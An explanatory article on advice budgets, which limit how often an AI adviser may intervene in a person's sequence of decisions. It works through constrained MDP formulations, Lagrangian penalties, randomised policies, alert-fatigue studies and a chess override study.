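# Advice budgets: limiting how often an AI system intervenes in human decisions, and why learned policies exceed the limit

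## What an advice budget is and why anyone would set one

An advice budget is a limit on how often an AI system may intervene while a person makes a series of decisions. For example, a driver facing ten junctions in an unfamiliar city might tell the navigation assistant to give advice at no more than two of them. The driver wants help at the junction where a wrong turn would add half an hour, but does not want advice at every one. The assistant therefore has to work out the best turn at each junction and also choose the two junctions where advice would help most.

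Researchers usually describe such an assistant using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave by trial and error. A *state* is the situation when a decision is made, here the junction and the traffic around it. An *action* is a choice available in that state, such as left, right or straight on. Each action leads to a new state, often partly by chance, and brings a *reward*, a number that records how well the step went. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. An *episode* is one complete run of the task with a fixed number of steps, written H, so the ten-junction trip is an episode with H = 10. The program looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average total over many repetitions of the same trip.

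An AI adviser also needs the option of saying nothing, which *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls *defer*. In the paper's model, the person already has a fixed, imperfect policy. At each step the machine either recommends an action or defers, leaving the person to act as they usually would. An *intervention* is any step at which the AI recommends an action, and the advice budget, D, is the number of interventions allowed in one episode. The person may also refuse advice. The *adherence level* is the probability that the person follows a given piece of advice in a given state. If a driver's adherence level is 0.3 at some junction, the driver will ignore seven in ten recommendations there on average, and each ignored recommendation still uses up one unit of the budget. Chen and colleagues therefore see no need for advice where the person already performs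 almost perfectly, or where the person performs badly but is unlikely to listen.

### An average, a cap and a share

"At most twice" could mean at most twice on every trip or at most twice per trip on average. Suppose the driver makes four trips of ten junctions each, and the assistant intervenes 0, 4, 1 and 3 times. The average is two per trip, so the assistant stays within the limit on average but exceeds it on the second and fourth trips.

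- An *expected budget* limits the average number of interventions over many episodes. These four trips are consistent with an expected budget of two.
- A *hard cap* is a limit that no single episode may exceed. The trips with three and four interventions both break a cap of two.
- A limit on the *share of cases* allows interventions in, say, 20 percent of all decisions. Eight interventions in forty decisions meet it exactly.

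If every trip has ten junctions, limiting interventions to 20 percent of junctions is the same as limiting them to an average of two per trip. But on a trip of fifty junctions, the 20 percent share allows ten interventions, while the cap still allows only two. An expected budget limits the policy's long-run average, so a policy that averages two interventions per trip can easily average three in a particular week.

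*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) presents one method for users who want a strict upper bound on interventions and another for users who are flexible. The right choice depends on why the user wants a limit. A driver who will switch the assistant off at the third interruption needs a strict cap of two. On a difficult trip, though, that cap forces the assistant to withhold a third piece of advice that the driver would have welcomed.

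A severity threshold is different from an advice budget. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' notes at the healthcare provider Penda and raises a red alert for serious problems. In testing, red alerts appeared too often over missing parts of the clinical history. Acknowledging one alert could also trigger another review, and clinicians could end up in a cycle of pop-ups. Penda responded by giving the model clearer explanations and worked examples of what deserved a red alert. These define how serious a problem has to be, but the number of alerts a clinician sees in a day still depends on how many serious problems arise.

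### Recommending, overriding and asking for help

An AI can intervene by recommending an action or by overriding the person's own, and the two count differently against a budget. Chen and colleagues study recommendations, which the AI gives before the person acts. Every recommendation counts, even one that matches what the person was about to do. Tan and colleagues study an assistant that observes the player's chosen action in the video games Lunar Lander and *Super Mario Bros.* and can override it with another. An intervention counts only when the two actions differ. A budget of two interventions therefore has more effect when the assistant overrides, because none are used on agreement and the player cannot refuse. Each override also takes more control from the player than a recommendation does.

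Some papers use similar language for the reverse arrangement, in which the AI acts and draws on a person's advice. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a hypothetical hospital that automates a treatment decision. The AI observes only the patient's corticosteroid level, while the physician also knows the patient's mood and economic circumstances. The AI may consider the physician's intended treatment for at most a set share of its running time, with later time counting less. In simulation, the AI's total reward was about 12,200 with no consultation, 13,000 with a share of one tenth, 18,700 with nine tenths and 19,650 with no limit. The physician does worse than random guessing, but the physician's choices still carry information about things the AI cannot observe, and the best policy is always to do the opposite of what the physician intends. The limit here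 applies to the AI's use of human input. From here on, "advice budget" means a limit on how often the AI intervenes when a person is in charge of the decision.

### Reasons for a limit

The most obvious reason to set an advice budget is that advice interrupts people. The *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a count from one large academic health system, where alerts that demand a click fired 53,106 times a month in inpatient care and took up about 71 hours of staff effort, or a little under five seconds per alert. If interruptions are a large burden, most of that burden probably comes from broken concentration, which the total hours don't capture.

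People may also want to do the task themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest that people value their autonomy when they are performing well and want guidance at critical moments, and they call advice at every step "annoying" in gaming, driving or sports. Tan and colleagues likewise argue that users of assistive robots and video games may want to feel as independent as possible, and they treat the number of interventions as a reasonable stand-in for the user's experience. Their experiments could not test this because the players were simulated.

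There is much better evidence for alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts because they get too many, or too many irrelevant ones. In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) studied a single alert at the University of California, Los Angeles health system. The alert appeared whenever a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression, and it didn't block the physician's work. The researchers counted the use of any option in the alert as a response, such as adding a diagnosis or confirming that treatment had begun. The data covered 55,649 visits, 418 physicians and 41 months.

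The researchers compared physicians by how many similar alerts they had seen in the previous 90 days. The top quarter had seen more than 720 and the bottom quarter fewer than 125. After adjustment for differences between physicians and between patients, the odds of a response in the top quarter were 0.38 times those in the bottom quarter, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.42. At that ratio, a physician who would otherwise respond half the time would respond about 28 percent of the time. Response rates also fell after alerts became more frequent. They held at 50 to 60 percent until June 2019, when the average number of other alerts in the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and then declined gradually over many months.

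The study is observational, so something else that changed over the same months could explain part of the decline. The most obvious alternatives are less likely, because the decline began before both a major software upgrade and the Covid-19 shutdown, and the result held when the researchers changed the model to remove fixed differences between physicians. However, more alerts did not always go with fewer responses. Physicians in the second-lowest quarter for alerts were slightly more likely to respond than those in the lowest, with odds 1.12 times as high.

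Other figures quoted for alert fatigue are weaker evidence than they look. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts at one Alabama hospital in 2023 and found that prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of them. In 70 percent of cases the patient had already received the drug, so many of those overrides were probably sound. A high override rate can mean tired clinicians or bad alerts. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. Murad and colleagues come close to that, but they did not judge whether each response was appropriate.

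Physicians generally find prescription alerts useful, even when there are too many. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) surveyed doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital, and a quarter replied. Of those, 76 percent found the alerts useful, 81 percent found them excessive and 55 percent sometimes dismissed them without examining the content. The hospital then removed two kinds of alert, which had accounted for about 13,000 alerts a month. Afterwards, the prescribing that one kind had flagged trended downwards. The other kind had flagged prescriptions with seven or more drugs, and the share of those rose by about half a percentage point. The researchers observed no patient harm, but removing the alerts was not entirely without effect. An advice budget carries a similar risk, because any advice it suppresses might have been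 useful.

The simplest models of advice do not account for this evidence. Chen and colleagues treat adherence as fixed for each state and piece of advice, regardless of how much advice came before, but the Los Angeles physicians' adherence did depend on earlier advice. A budget is a rough way to protect adherence from that effect.

The alternative to a budget is to model directly how advice affects the user. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) starts with a driver who gets a stream of collision warnings while parking in a familiar home garage. In the paper's simulation, engagement is the probability that the user follows the next piece of advice. Each redundant piece cuts engagement by 30 percent, so three in a row reduce it from 1 to about 0.34. Over 100 decisions that alternated between familiar and unfamiliar situations, simulated users made 85 percent of decisions correctly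 with constant advice, 77 percent with no advice, and 91 percent with a policy that planned around their engagement and had no budget. Steyvers and Mayer assumed this loss of engagement and had not tested it on people. Even under that assumption, constant advice was the best policy when simulated users got 20 or 30 percent of the familiar decisions wrong.

The last reason is to prevent over-reliance, since a person who gets help at every step may never learn to manage without it. Tan and colleagues mention employee training, where the AI should gradually reduce its assistance so that the trainee learns the task. This expectation is sensible, but their experiments did not test it. Reducing assistance gradually also requires a budget that shrinks over time, not a constant D.

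### From teaching programs to advising people

The idea of an advice budget came from work on programs that teach other programs. Lisa Torrey and Matthew Taylor presented "Teaching on a budget: Agents advising agents in reinforcement learning" at a 2013 conference on autonomous agents. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017), a teacher program suggests moves to a student program that is learning to play Pac-Man, and every teaching task has a finite advice budget.

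Fachantidis and colleagues also consider advising people in their 2017 paper. They give the example of a hint system for human players, which would have to ration its hints because human attention is limited. They add that a human player could not be expected to announce each intended move in advance, as several earlier methods required of the student. Their experiments, however, used only software students. Their setting also differs from the driver's because the student always follows the advice, the budget can cover many of the student's episodes, and the advice is meant to help the student learn faster or better. Chen and colleagues instead try to improve the result without changing the person's habits.

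The Pac-Man teacher keeps count of the advice it has left and can give no more once the count reaches zero. An expected budget doesn't cut off advice this way, so whether a policy stays within it depends on how often the states that trigger advice come up. That frequency depends on the road network, the driver's habits and the driver's willingness to follow advice.

Suppose the assistant advises at every junction where a wrong turn leads onto the motorway, and early data suggest two such junctions per trip. If drivers ignore the advice more often than the data suggested, they end up on the motorway and meet more of these junctions, so the true average might be three. Tan and colleagues point out that the interventions in an episode, here a trip, can't be fully counted until it ends. Estimating an average takes many episodes, and the policy keeps changing during training, so most of the trips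 already counted came from earlier policies. Even if the driver's budget is simple to state, an assistant that is still learning can't yet tell how much advice its policy will give.

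## Writing the budget as a constrained decision problem

An assistant that already knew the road network, the driver's habits and the driver's willingness to follow advice could calculate in advance how much advice any policy would give on average. Chen and colleagues define the problem for such an assistant as finding the advice policy that gives the best results within the budget, given a model of how a person behaves with and without advice. An assistant that must learn the model from data will make errors, but it is trying to solve the same problem.

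### How the person responds to advice

The person's task is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard mathematical model of a series of decisions. It consists of the states, actions, rewards (here between 0 and 1) and H steps introduced earlier, plus the probability of moving to each possible next state. These probabilities depend on the current state, the action and the step, but not on how the person reached that state.

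Without advice, the person takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s). These probabilities are the person's fixed policy. Let θ(s, b) be the adherence level for recommendation b in state s. The probability that the person ends up taking action a is then:

- π(a | s), if the adviser defers
- θ(s, a), if the adviser recommends a
- (1 − θ(s, b)) × π(a | s) / (1 − π(b | s)), if the adviser recommends a different action b.

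In the last case, the person rejects the advice. They then choose as they usually would, but without the rejected action, and dividing by 1 − π(b | s) makes the remaining probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a driver at a junction usually turns left 50 percent of the time, goes straight 30 percent of the time and turns right 20 percent of the time. Turning right earns a reward of 1, going straight earns 0.5 and turning left earns 0. If the assistant defers, the expected reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the assistant recommends turning right and the adherence level for that advice is 0.6, the driver turns right with probability 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is split between left and straight in the usual ratio of five to three, which gives 0.25 and 0.15. The expected reward is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.675, so the advice adds 0.325 at this step.

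The best action is not always the best one to recommend. Julien Grand-Clément and Jean Pauphilet had already made this point in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, which distinguishes the policy an algorithm recommends from the policy a person carries out. Suppose the driver would follow "turn right" only 30 percent of the time but "go straight" 90 percent of the time. Recommending the right turn gives an expected reward of about 0.43, and recommending straight on gives about 0.48, so the assistant should recommend going straight even though turning right is the better action.

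The formula also gives odd results when adherence is very low, because θ is the probability that the person takes the recommended action, including the times they would have taken it anyway. If the driver turns left half the time but has an adherence of only 0.1 for "turn left", recommending the left turn cuts left turns from 50 percent to 10 percent. The expected reward becomes 0.63, and an assistant relying on the formula would recommend the worst road to keep the driver off it. Chen and colleagues rule this out in one of their proofs by assuming that advice never makes the recommended action less likely. Under that assumption, they show that a more compliant person never worsens the best achievable result. An adviser with a more compliant driver can always defer some of the time and reproduce exactly what would have happened with a less compliant one. This also uses less advice, so the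 argument still works under an expected budget.

### The problem from the adviser's side

The adviser does not control the driver's action, only the recommendation. To work out what a recommendation leads to, it has to average over everything the driver might do in response. For a recommendation or deferral m in state s, the adviser's reward and transition probabilities are:

- r_M(s, m) = the sum, over the person's actions a, of r(s, a) × P(a | s, m)
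- p_M(s′ | s, m) = the sum, over the person's actions a, of p(s′ | s, a) × P(a | s, m)

P(a | s, m) is the probability from the three cases above, and s′ is the next state. For instance, if turning left at the junction always leads onto the motorway, recommending the right turn with adherence 0.6 lowers the chance of ending up there from 0.5 to 0.25.

After this averaging, the driver no longer has to be modeled separately. The adviser faces an ordinary MDP with the same states as the driver's and one additional action, defer. If advice were unlimited, any standard planning method would find the best policy.

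The budget turns this into a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which has a limit on the expected total of some cost as well as a reward to maximise. Here each recommendation costs 1 and deferring costs 0, so the expected total cost is the expected number of interventions. The problem is:

maximise the expected total of r_M over the H steps, subject to: expected number of interventions ≤ D.

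Chen and colleagues introduce this formulation to handle requests such as "in H steps, I want advice no more than D times". The formula limits only the expected number of times the system gives advice, whereas most people would take the request to mean a hard cap.

This CMDP is easy in one respect, because the adviser can always stay within its budget by giving no advice. Many other constrained problems have no solution, because no policy can satisfy every limit.

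### Solving it with a linear program

The usual way to solve an MDP with a fixed number of steps is to work backwards. The planner finds the best action in every state at the last step, uses those answers to find the best actions at the step before, and continues back to the start. This works because the best choice in a state depends only on what can happen from there onwards. With a budget, whether the assistant should advise at the tenth junction also depends on how much advice the policy gives at the other nine, including on trips where the driver took a different road and never reached the tenth. For this reason, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) warn in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that backward planning may fail in a CMDP, and they describe an alternative that goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject.

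The alternative is to choose how often each situation and action should occur, and to work out the policy afterwards. Let q_h(s, m) be the probability that, at step h, the person is in state s and the adviser chooses m. Researchers call the full set of these probabilities an *occupancy measure*. Both the expected reward and the expected number of interventions are simple weighted sums of them:

- Expected reward is the sum of q_h(s, m) × r_M(s, m) over all steps, states and choices.
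- Expected interventions are the sum of q_h(s, m) over all steps and states and every choice except defer.

The probabilities the planner chooses must describe something that could really happen. None can be negative. At the first step, the probabilities for each state must add up to the chance of starting there. At every later step, the chance of being in a state must equal the total chance of arriving in it from the step before, given p_M. These conditions and the budget are all linear, so the result is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to linear equations and inequalities, which standard software can solve.

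The policy recovered from the solution has the adviser choose m in state s at step h with probability q_h(s, m) divided by the sum of q_h(s, ·) over all the choices. For example, suppose that under the solution a driver reaches a difficult junction on 30 percent of trips and gets advice there on 20 percent of all trips. The assistant should then advise on two-thirds of the occasions when the driver reaches the junction.

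Solving the whole problem at once matters when pieces of advice depend on one another. Chen and colleagues built such a case in a version of the video game *Flappy Bird*, where a player steers a bird through a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. Without advice, their simulated greedy player takes an early star and then hits a wall. Steering the bird through the wall to two other stars takes at least two pieces of advice. A planner that evaluated each piece separately could miss this route, because the benefit comes only from combining them.

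The computing time for a linear program grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, as *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) notes, but the problem itself can be very large because it has one unknown for every combination of step, state and choice. Chen and colleagues also tested a driving game in which the state is the content of nine road cells, each empty or containing a stone or a car, which makes 19,683 states. With ten steps, three moves and the option to defer, a linear program for this game would have 787,320 unknowns. The researchers found even planning without a budget slow in this game, and updated the policy only once every 8,000 episodes. A realistic description of traffic would have far more states.

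### Putting the budget into the reward

A second approach replaces the constraint with a fixed penalty β for each intervention. The adviser's reward becomes r_M(s, m) − β when it recommends something and stays at r_M(s, defer) when it defers. For any given β, this is an ordinary MDP again, so backward planning works.

The *Lagrangian* connects this price of advice to the budget. For a policy and a price β of zero or more, it is:

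L = expected reward + β × (D − expected interventions)

For any policy within the budget, the second term of L is zero or more, so L is at least as large as the policy's expected reward. The highest L that any policy can reach with a given Lagrange multiplier is therefore an upper bound on the reward achievable within the budget. A badly chosen multiplier makes this bound too high, so the *dual problem* is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound. In a CMDP, the lowest bound equals the best reward achievable within the budget, a property called *strong duality*. Efroni and colleagues rely on this property for methods that avoid solving a large linear program. Their analysis assumes that at least one policy stays strictly below the limit, and a policy that never gives advice meets this condition whenever D is above zero.

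The optimal Lagrange multiplier measures how much the expected reward would rise per additional unit of the budget D, at least for small changes. It is zero if the budget is larger than the best policy needs. If it is above zero, the optimal policy uses the whole budget on average.

### Ten decisions and a budget of two

Suppose an episode consists of ten decisions. Each is hard with probability 0.3 and easy with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and the adviser can see which kind it is. Advice adds 0.5 to the expected reward on a hard decision and 0.1 on an easy one. These figures account for the chance that the person ignores the advice. Nothing that happens at one decision affects the next. The expected budget is D = 2.

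At a given price, the adviser should recommend something whenever the gain exceeds the price. That produces only three different rules:

| Price of advice | Decisions that get advice | Expected interventions | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | All ten | 10 | 2.2 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.5 | Every hard one | 3 | 1.5 |
| Above 0.5 | None | 0 | 0 |

None of the rules gives two pieces of advice in expectation. As the penalty per piece of advice rises past 0.5, the expected number drops from three to zero. A designer who searched for the right penalty by trial and error would find that 0.49 leads to 50% more advice than the budget allows and 0.51 leads to none.

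The linear program avoids this problem. Let x be the probability of advising on a hard decision and y the probability of advising on an easy one. There are three hard decisions and seven easy ones on average, so the expected gain is 1.5x + 0.7y and the expected number of interventions is 3x + 7y. Each intervention gains 0.5 on a hard decision and only 0.1 on an easy one, so the whole budget of two interventions should go to hard decisions. Setting 3x = 2 gives x = 2/3 and y = 0, for an expected gain of 1.0. Spreading the same budget evenly, by advising on every decision with probability 0.2, would gain only 0.44.

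The ceilings from the Lagrangian agree. The ceiling is 2.2 when the multiplier is 0, 1.4 at 0.1, 1.2 at 0.3, 1.0 at 0.5, and 1.2 at 0.6. It is lowest at 0.5, so that is the best multiplier, and raising the budget from 2 to 2.1 would add 0.05 to the expected gain.

At a penalty of exactly 0.5, though, the benefit of advising on a hard decision equals the penalty. Advising on all the hard decisions, none of them or two-thirds of them therefore gives the same score after the penalty. The policy that is optimal under the budget is one of many that tie for the best score, and the penalty doesn't distinguish it from the others. A planning program that breaks ties in favour of advising will give three pieces of advice on average.

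### Why the best policy often involves chance

This happens in constrained problems generally. An MDP without constraints always has a best policy that is *deterministic*, meaning that it always makes the same choice in the same state at the same step. Replacing the budget with a fixed penalty for each piece of advice produces an MDP without constraints, so for every penalty some deterministic policy is among the best. But the best policy under a budget may need to randomise. When it does, the right penalty gives that policy the same score as at least one deterministic policy that either exceeds the budget or leaves part of it unused. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues use this argument in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to show that finding the right penalty does not, in general, solve the constrained problem.

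Their example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in a third region between them. The best policy is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at each step. Under the penalties that match these requirements, every region earns the robot the same reward, so all policies are equally good, including one that stays in a single region forever. Chen and colleagues describe applying a penalty and imposing a budget as equivalent. The best penalty does give the correct optimal value, but a policy that is optimal under that penalty may exceed the budget.

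The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the same objection with a two-state example. There is a main reward and a second reward that must average at least zero, and only immediate rewards count. From the left state, moving right earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second, while staying earns 0 on both. The right state earns 1 on both. If three-quarters of episodes start on the left, the only deterministic policy that meets the requirement is to stay there, which earns an average main reward of 0.25. Staying with probability two-thirds also meets it and earns 0.5.

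The right probability in that example depends on how often episodes start on the left. Similarly, a navigation assistant that uses its advice budget optimally for trips starting in the suburbs will not generally do so for trips starting in the city centre, even at junctions that both kinds of trip pass through. Without a budget, one policy can be optimal from every starting point.

A single budget requires very little randomisation. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a problem with K constraints on long-run averages never needs randomisation in more than K states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows a similar result for discounted rewards, where later rewards count for less. With M constraints, the best policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation. Randomisation can also be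 measured by how many deterministic policies must be mixed, and the classical bound is one more than the number of constraints. In a model of remote sensors with long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) tightens this bound by counting only the constraints that bind and are not redundant. One advice budget therefore requires a mixture of two deterministic policies, typically one that exceeds the budget and one that leaves some of it unused.

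In the ten-decision problem, this means there are several ways to reach the optimum of 1.0:

- The adviser randomises at every hard decision and speaks with probability two-thirds.
- It advises on every hard decision among the first six, on a hard seventh decision with probability two-thirds, and on nothing after that. This uses 1.8 + 0.2 = 2 interventions on average and randomises at only one point.
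- It draws lots before the episode starts. With probability two-thirds it will advise on every hard decision, and otherwise it will stay silent throughout.

All three policies have the same expected gain and the same expected number of interventions, so they are equivalent in the CMDP, but the driver would notice the difference. If the assistant decides at random before each trip whether to stay silent, the driver gets no advice on a third of trips and an average of three interventions on the rest.

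An adviser that uses neither chance nor memory does slightly worse. Its best policy is to advise on hard decisions at six of the ten steps, which uses 1.8 of the budget and gains 0.9. Chen and colleagues define the adviser's policies as deterministic. This restriction doesn't reduce the achievable gain when advice is unlimited, but strong duality under an expected budget requires randomised policies as well. Without them, the lowest upper bound on the gain in this problem is still 1.0, which this adviser can't reach.

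*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out, however, that randomisation raises questions of accountability and explainability in fields such as autonomous driving. A driver who was warned at a difficult junction on Monday but not on Tuesday would reasonably ask why, and chance is a poor explanation, especially after an accident. Requiring a deterministic policy, though, makes the problem harder to solve. The post shows that, in a general CMDP, merely checking whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known and most computer scientists believe none exists.

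A policy can avoid randomising by rotating between choices on a schedule. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* shows that, for a single constraint on a long-run average, such a policy can do just as well as one that randomises. In the ten-decision problem, the adviser could count hard decisions across episodes, advise on two, skip the third and repeat. Its long-run average would be exactly two interventions per episode. This schedule is easier to explain than a random draw, but the driver at every third hard junction is still denied help for a reason unrelated to that junction.

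Randomisation is needed because the budget is an average. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when a limit must hold at every moment of every episode, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any randomised one.

### What makes a state critical

Many people would find it hard to say what price they put on an interruption. Chen and colleagues still see a use for the price, as a way of ranking the states where advice matters most. They call advice that survives a price *pertinent*, and their Proposition 1 gives a guarantee about it. If the best policy at price β recommends action m in state s, then:

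Q*(s, m) − V_H(s) ≥ β

Q*(s, m) is the expected total reward from recommending m in state s and then following the best advice policy for the rest of the episode, with no penalty for giving advice. V_H(s) is the expected total reward from state s if the adviser gives no advice for the rest of the episode.

To prove this, note that staying silent to the end is always possible and incurs no penalty. If a policy chooses to speak when each piece of advice carries a penalty β, its expected return minus the penalties for this piece and all later ones must therefore be at least V_H(s). Dropping the later penalties can only increase the total, and moving the remaining β to the other side gives the inequality.

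The guarantee is weaker than it may look, because it compares a whole episode of free advice with a whole episode of no advice and so does not isolate the value of the current recommendation. Suppose the first of the ten decisions is easy, and advising on it is worth 0.1. Free advice on the other nine is worth 9 × 0.22 = 1.98 on average, so the left side of the inequality is 2.08. The inequality therefore holds at this decision for every price up to 2.08, although the priced policy stops advising there once the price passes 0.1. A large gap between Q* and V_H may simply reflect the value of later advice.

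A better test of whether a state is critical is to compare the value of speaking now with the value of deferring now, assuming the adviser follows the best priced policy afterwards in both cases. The priced policy speaks when the difference is greater than β, defers when it is smaller, and may do either when it equals β. In the ten-decision problem, this test gives the correct differences of 0.5 for hard decisions and 0.1 for easy ones.

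Even with this test, raising the penalty per recommendation does not always produce a consistent ranking of states. Suppose an assistant can save a driver 10 minutes by recommending the bypass at the start of the trip. Alternatively, it can give two recommendations later, in the town centre, which together save 11 minutes but individually save nothing. At a penalty of half a minute per recommendation, the town centre is better, with a net saving of 10 minutes against 9.5. At a penalty of two minutes, the bypass is better, with 8 minutes against 7. The assistant now gives one recommendation instead of two, but it gives it at the start of the trip, where it previously gave none, so whether that state counts as critical depends on the penalty.

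In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the policy that was penalized for each piece of advice helped each player where that player's habits were weakest. Their main *Flappy Bird* map begins with a stretch of mostly stars, continues with mostly walls and ends with a mixture. One simulated player chases stars and another avoids walls. With a penalty of 0.3 and one star worth 1, the policy advised the star-chaser almost only in the second and third stretches, and the wall-avoider mainly in the first and third. The paper illustrates this with typical games and does not count how often it happened.

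### What the model takes for granted

The model's most important assumption is that a person who gets no advice behaves as they would if the adviser did not exist. Real people can draw conclusions from silence. With the optimal policy for the ten-decision problem, an average episode has eight silent decisions, of which seven are easy and one is hard. The chance that a decision is hard is therefore 12.5 percent when the adviser is silent, compared with 30 percent overall. A driver who noticed this might relax whenever the assistant said nothing, and would then do worse at the hard junctions that got no advice because of the budget. The calculated gain of 1.0 does not include that loss.

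Adherence is also assumed to be fixed. If it fell after a lot of advice, as it did among the Los Angeles physicians, the gain from advising on a hard decision would no longer be a constant 0.5. Adding the amount of recent advice to the state would account for this, but it would multiply the number of states and require measuring how quickly adherence falls.

The model also counts ignored recommendations against the budget, which affects which decisions get advice. Suppose a recommendation at one junction would gain 1.0 if followed, and the driver follows it 30 percent of the time. A recommendation at another junction would gain 0.5, and the driver follows it 90 percent of the time. The expected gains per recommendation are 0.3 and 0.45, so the second junction should get advice first. If only followed advice counted, the gains per unit of budget would be 1.0 and 0.5, and the order would be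 reversed. Counting every recommendation makes sense if the budget is meant to limit interruptions, because ignored advice still interrupts. If it is meant to keep the person from depending on the assistant, it would make more sense to count only the advice they follow.

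## Choosing which decisions to spend advice on, and what trials with people found

When every probability is known, a linear program can choose when to give advice. The probabilities are rarely known when advising real people, and a game like chess has too many positions to list. Researchers who test limited advice on people therefore use a simpler method, estimating how much an intervention would help at each decision and giving advice where the estimate is highest.

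### What one intervention is worth

Early rules for choosing when to advise came from work on programs that teach other programs. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two of them. With *early advising*, the teacher advises in every state the student reaches until the budget runs out, on the theory that early states matter most for learning. With *importance advising*, the teacher compares its values for the best and worst actions in a state, and advises if the gap exceeds a threshold. The gap measures how much worse the worst action is than the best, but not how likely the student is to choose it unaided, so a junction with one disastrous exit scores highly even if the driver has never taken that exit.

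A better measure starts from the person's own behaviour. As before, let V_H(s) be the expected total reward from state s if the person handles the rest of the episode alone. Let Q_H(s, a) be the expected total if action a is the next action and the person handles everything after it. The value of an intervention is the difference:

Δ(s, a) = Q_H(s, a) − V_H(s)

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) use this difference to decide where to intervene and which action to choose. Their assistant overrides the person, so the chosen action always happens. If the assistant only recommends an action, the person may refuse it, so we have to average Q_H over the possible responses, using the adherence model from the previous section.

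Suppose a driver comes to a junction. The side road always takes 28 minutes. The motorway takes 20 minutes, or 45 if the driver misses the exit, which this driver does 40 percent of the time. The motorway takes this driver 30 minutes on average, so the side road is the better choice. Without advice, the driver takes the motorway three times in four and averages 29.5 minutes, so sending them down the side road saves 1.5 minutes. A route planner that assumed perfect driving would send them down the motorway, making the average trip half a minute longer than it is without advice.

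### Deciding when to use it

If the assistant can intervene only once on this trip, it should stay silent at the junction and point out the exit if the driver ends up on the motorway. The motorway then takes 20 minutes and the average trip takes 22, a saving of 7.5 minutes.

Choosing when to use a single opportunity without knowing what will come later is an *optimal stopping* problem. The assistant could identify the moment with the largest gain only from a full record of the trip, so during the trip it has to compare the gain from intervening now with the expected value of saving the intervention for later.

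For example, suppose a trip has ten junctions and the assistant can advise at only one of them. Advice at each junction would save between 0 and 10 minutes, with every amount equally likely and independent of the other junctions. The assistant learns the saving when the driver reaches the junction. If it hasn't advised before the tenth junction, it should advise there whatever the saving, which will be 5 minutes on average. At the ninth, it should therefore advise only if the saving is more than 5 minutes. Working backwards, the threshold is 6.25 minutes at the eighth junction and about 8.5 at the first. This rule saves 8.6 minutes per trip on average. Perfect foresight would save 9.1, and advising at a random junction would save 5.

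When deciding whether to use one of several interventions, the assistant also has to consider what it could do with the rest. *Optimal multiple stopping time problem* (2009) proves that a problem with d stopping times reduces to a nested series of problems with one stopping time each. The reward for using an intervention becomes its immediate gain plus the value of the best plan for the remaining d − 1. In the ten-junction example, an assistant with two interventions should use one at the first junction if it would save more than about 7.6 minutes. The threshold for an assistant with only one is higher, at 8.5 minutes, because using it at the first junction leaves none for later.

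Later interventions can also change which action is best now. On the trip to the station, the side road was the right recommendation only if the driver would get no further help. An assistant with two interventions can point out the exit later, so it should recommend the motorway at the junction. Together, the two interventions save 9.5 minutes.

### The chess study

Narayanan and colleagues tested these ideas in chess, which has billions of recorded games by players of known strength. A player's *rating* is a number that rises with wins and falls with losses. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, plays almost perfectly.

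The researchers set a budget B, the largest expected share of moves at which the AI may override the player. In a game of 40 moves, B = 0.05 allows two overrides on average, though a single game may have more. The problem is to choose how often to override in each position, and with which move, to maximise the player's expected result within that budget.

An exact solution would need the value of each position for a player who will get more help later. That value depends on the intervention policy the researchers are trying to find, so they approximate it with Q_H and V_H, as if each intervention were the last. The assistant then overrides whenever the best available Δ exceeds a fixed threshold, which has the same role as the price of advice in the previous section.

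This approximation ignores later help, which made the motorway the right choice in the station example. It also sets the threshold using positions from unassisted games, although overrides lead to different positions. Both errors should be small when overrides are rare, and the researchers justify the method only for small budgets.

Q_H and V_H were estimated using a neural network trained on 256 million positions from the chess website Lichess, with players rated from 400 to 2800. Given a position and a player's rating, the network predicts the player's likely moves and the game's likely result.

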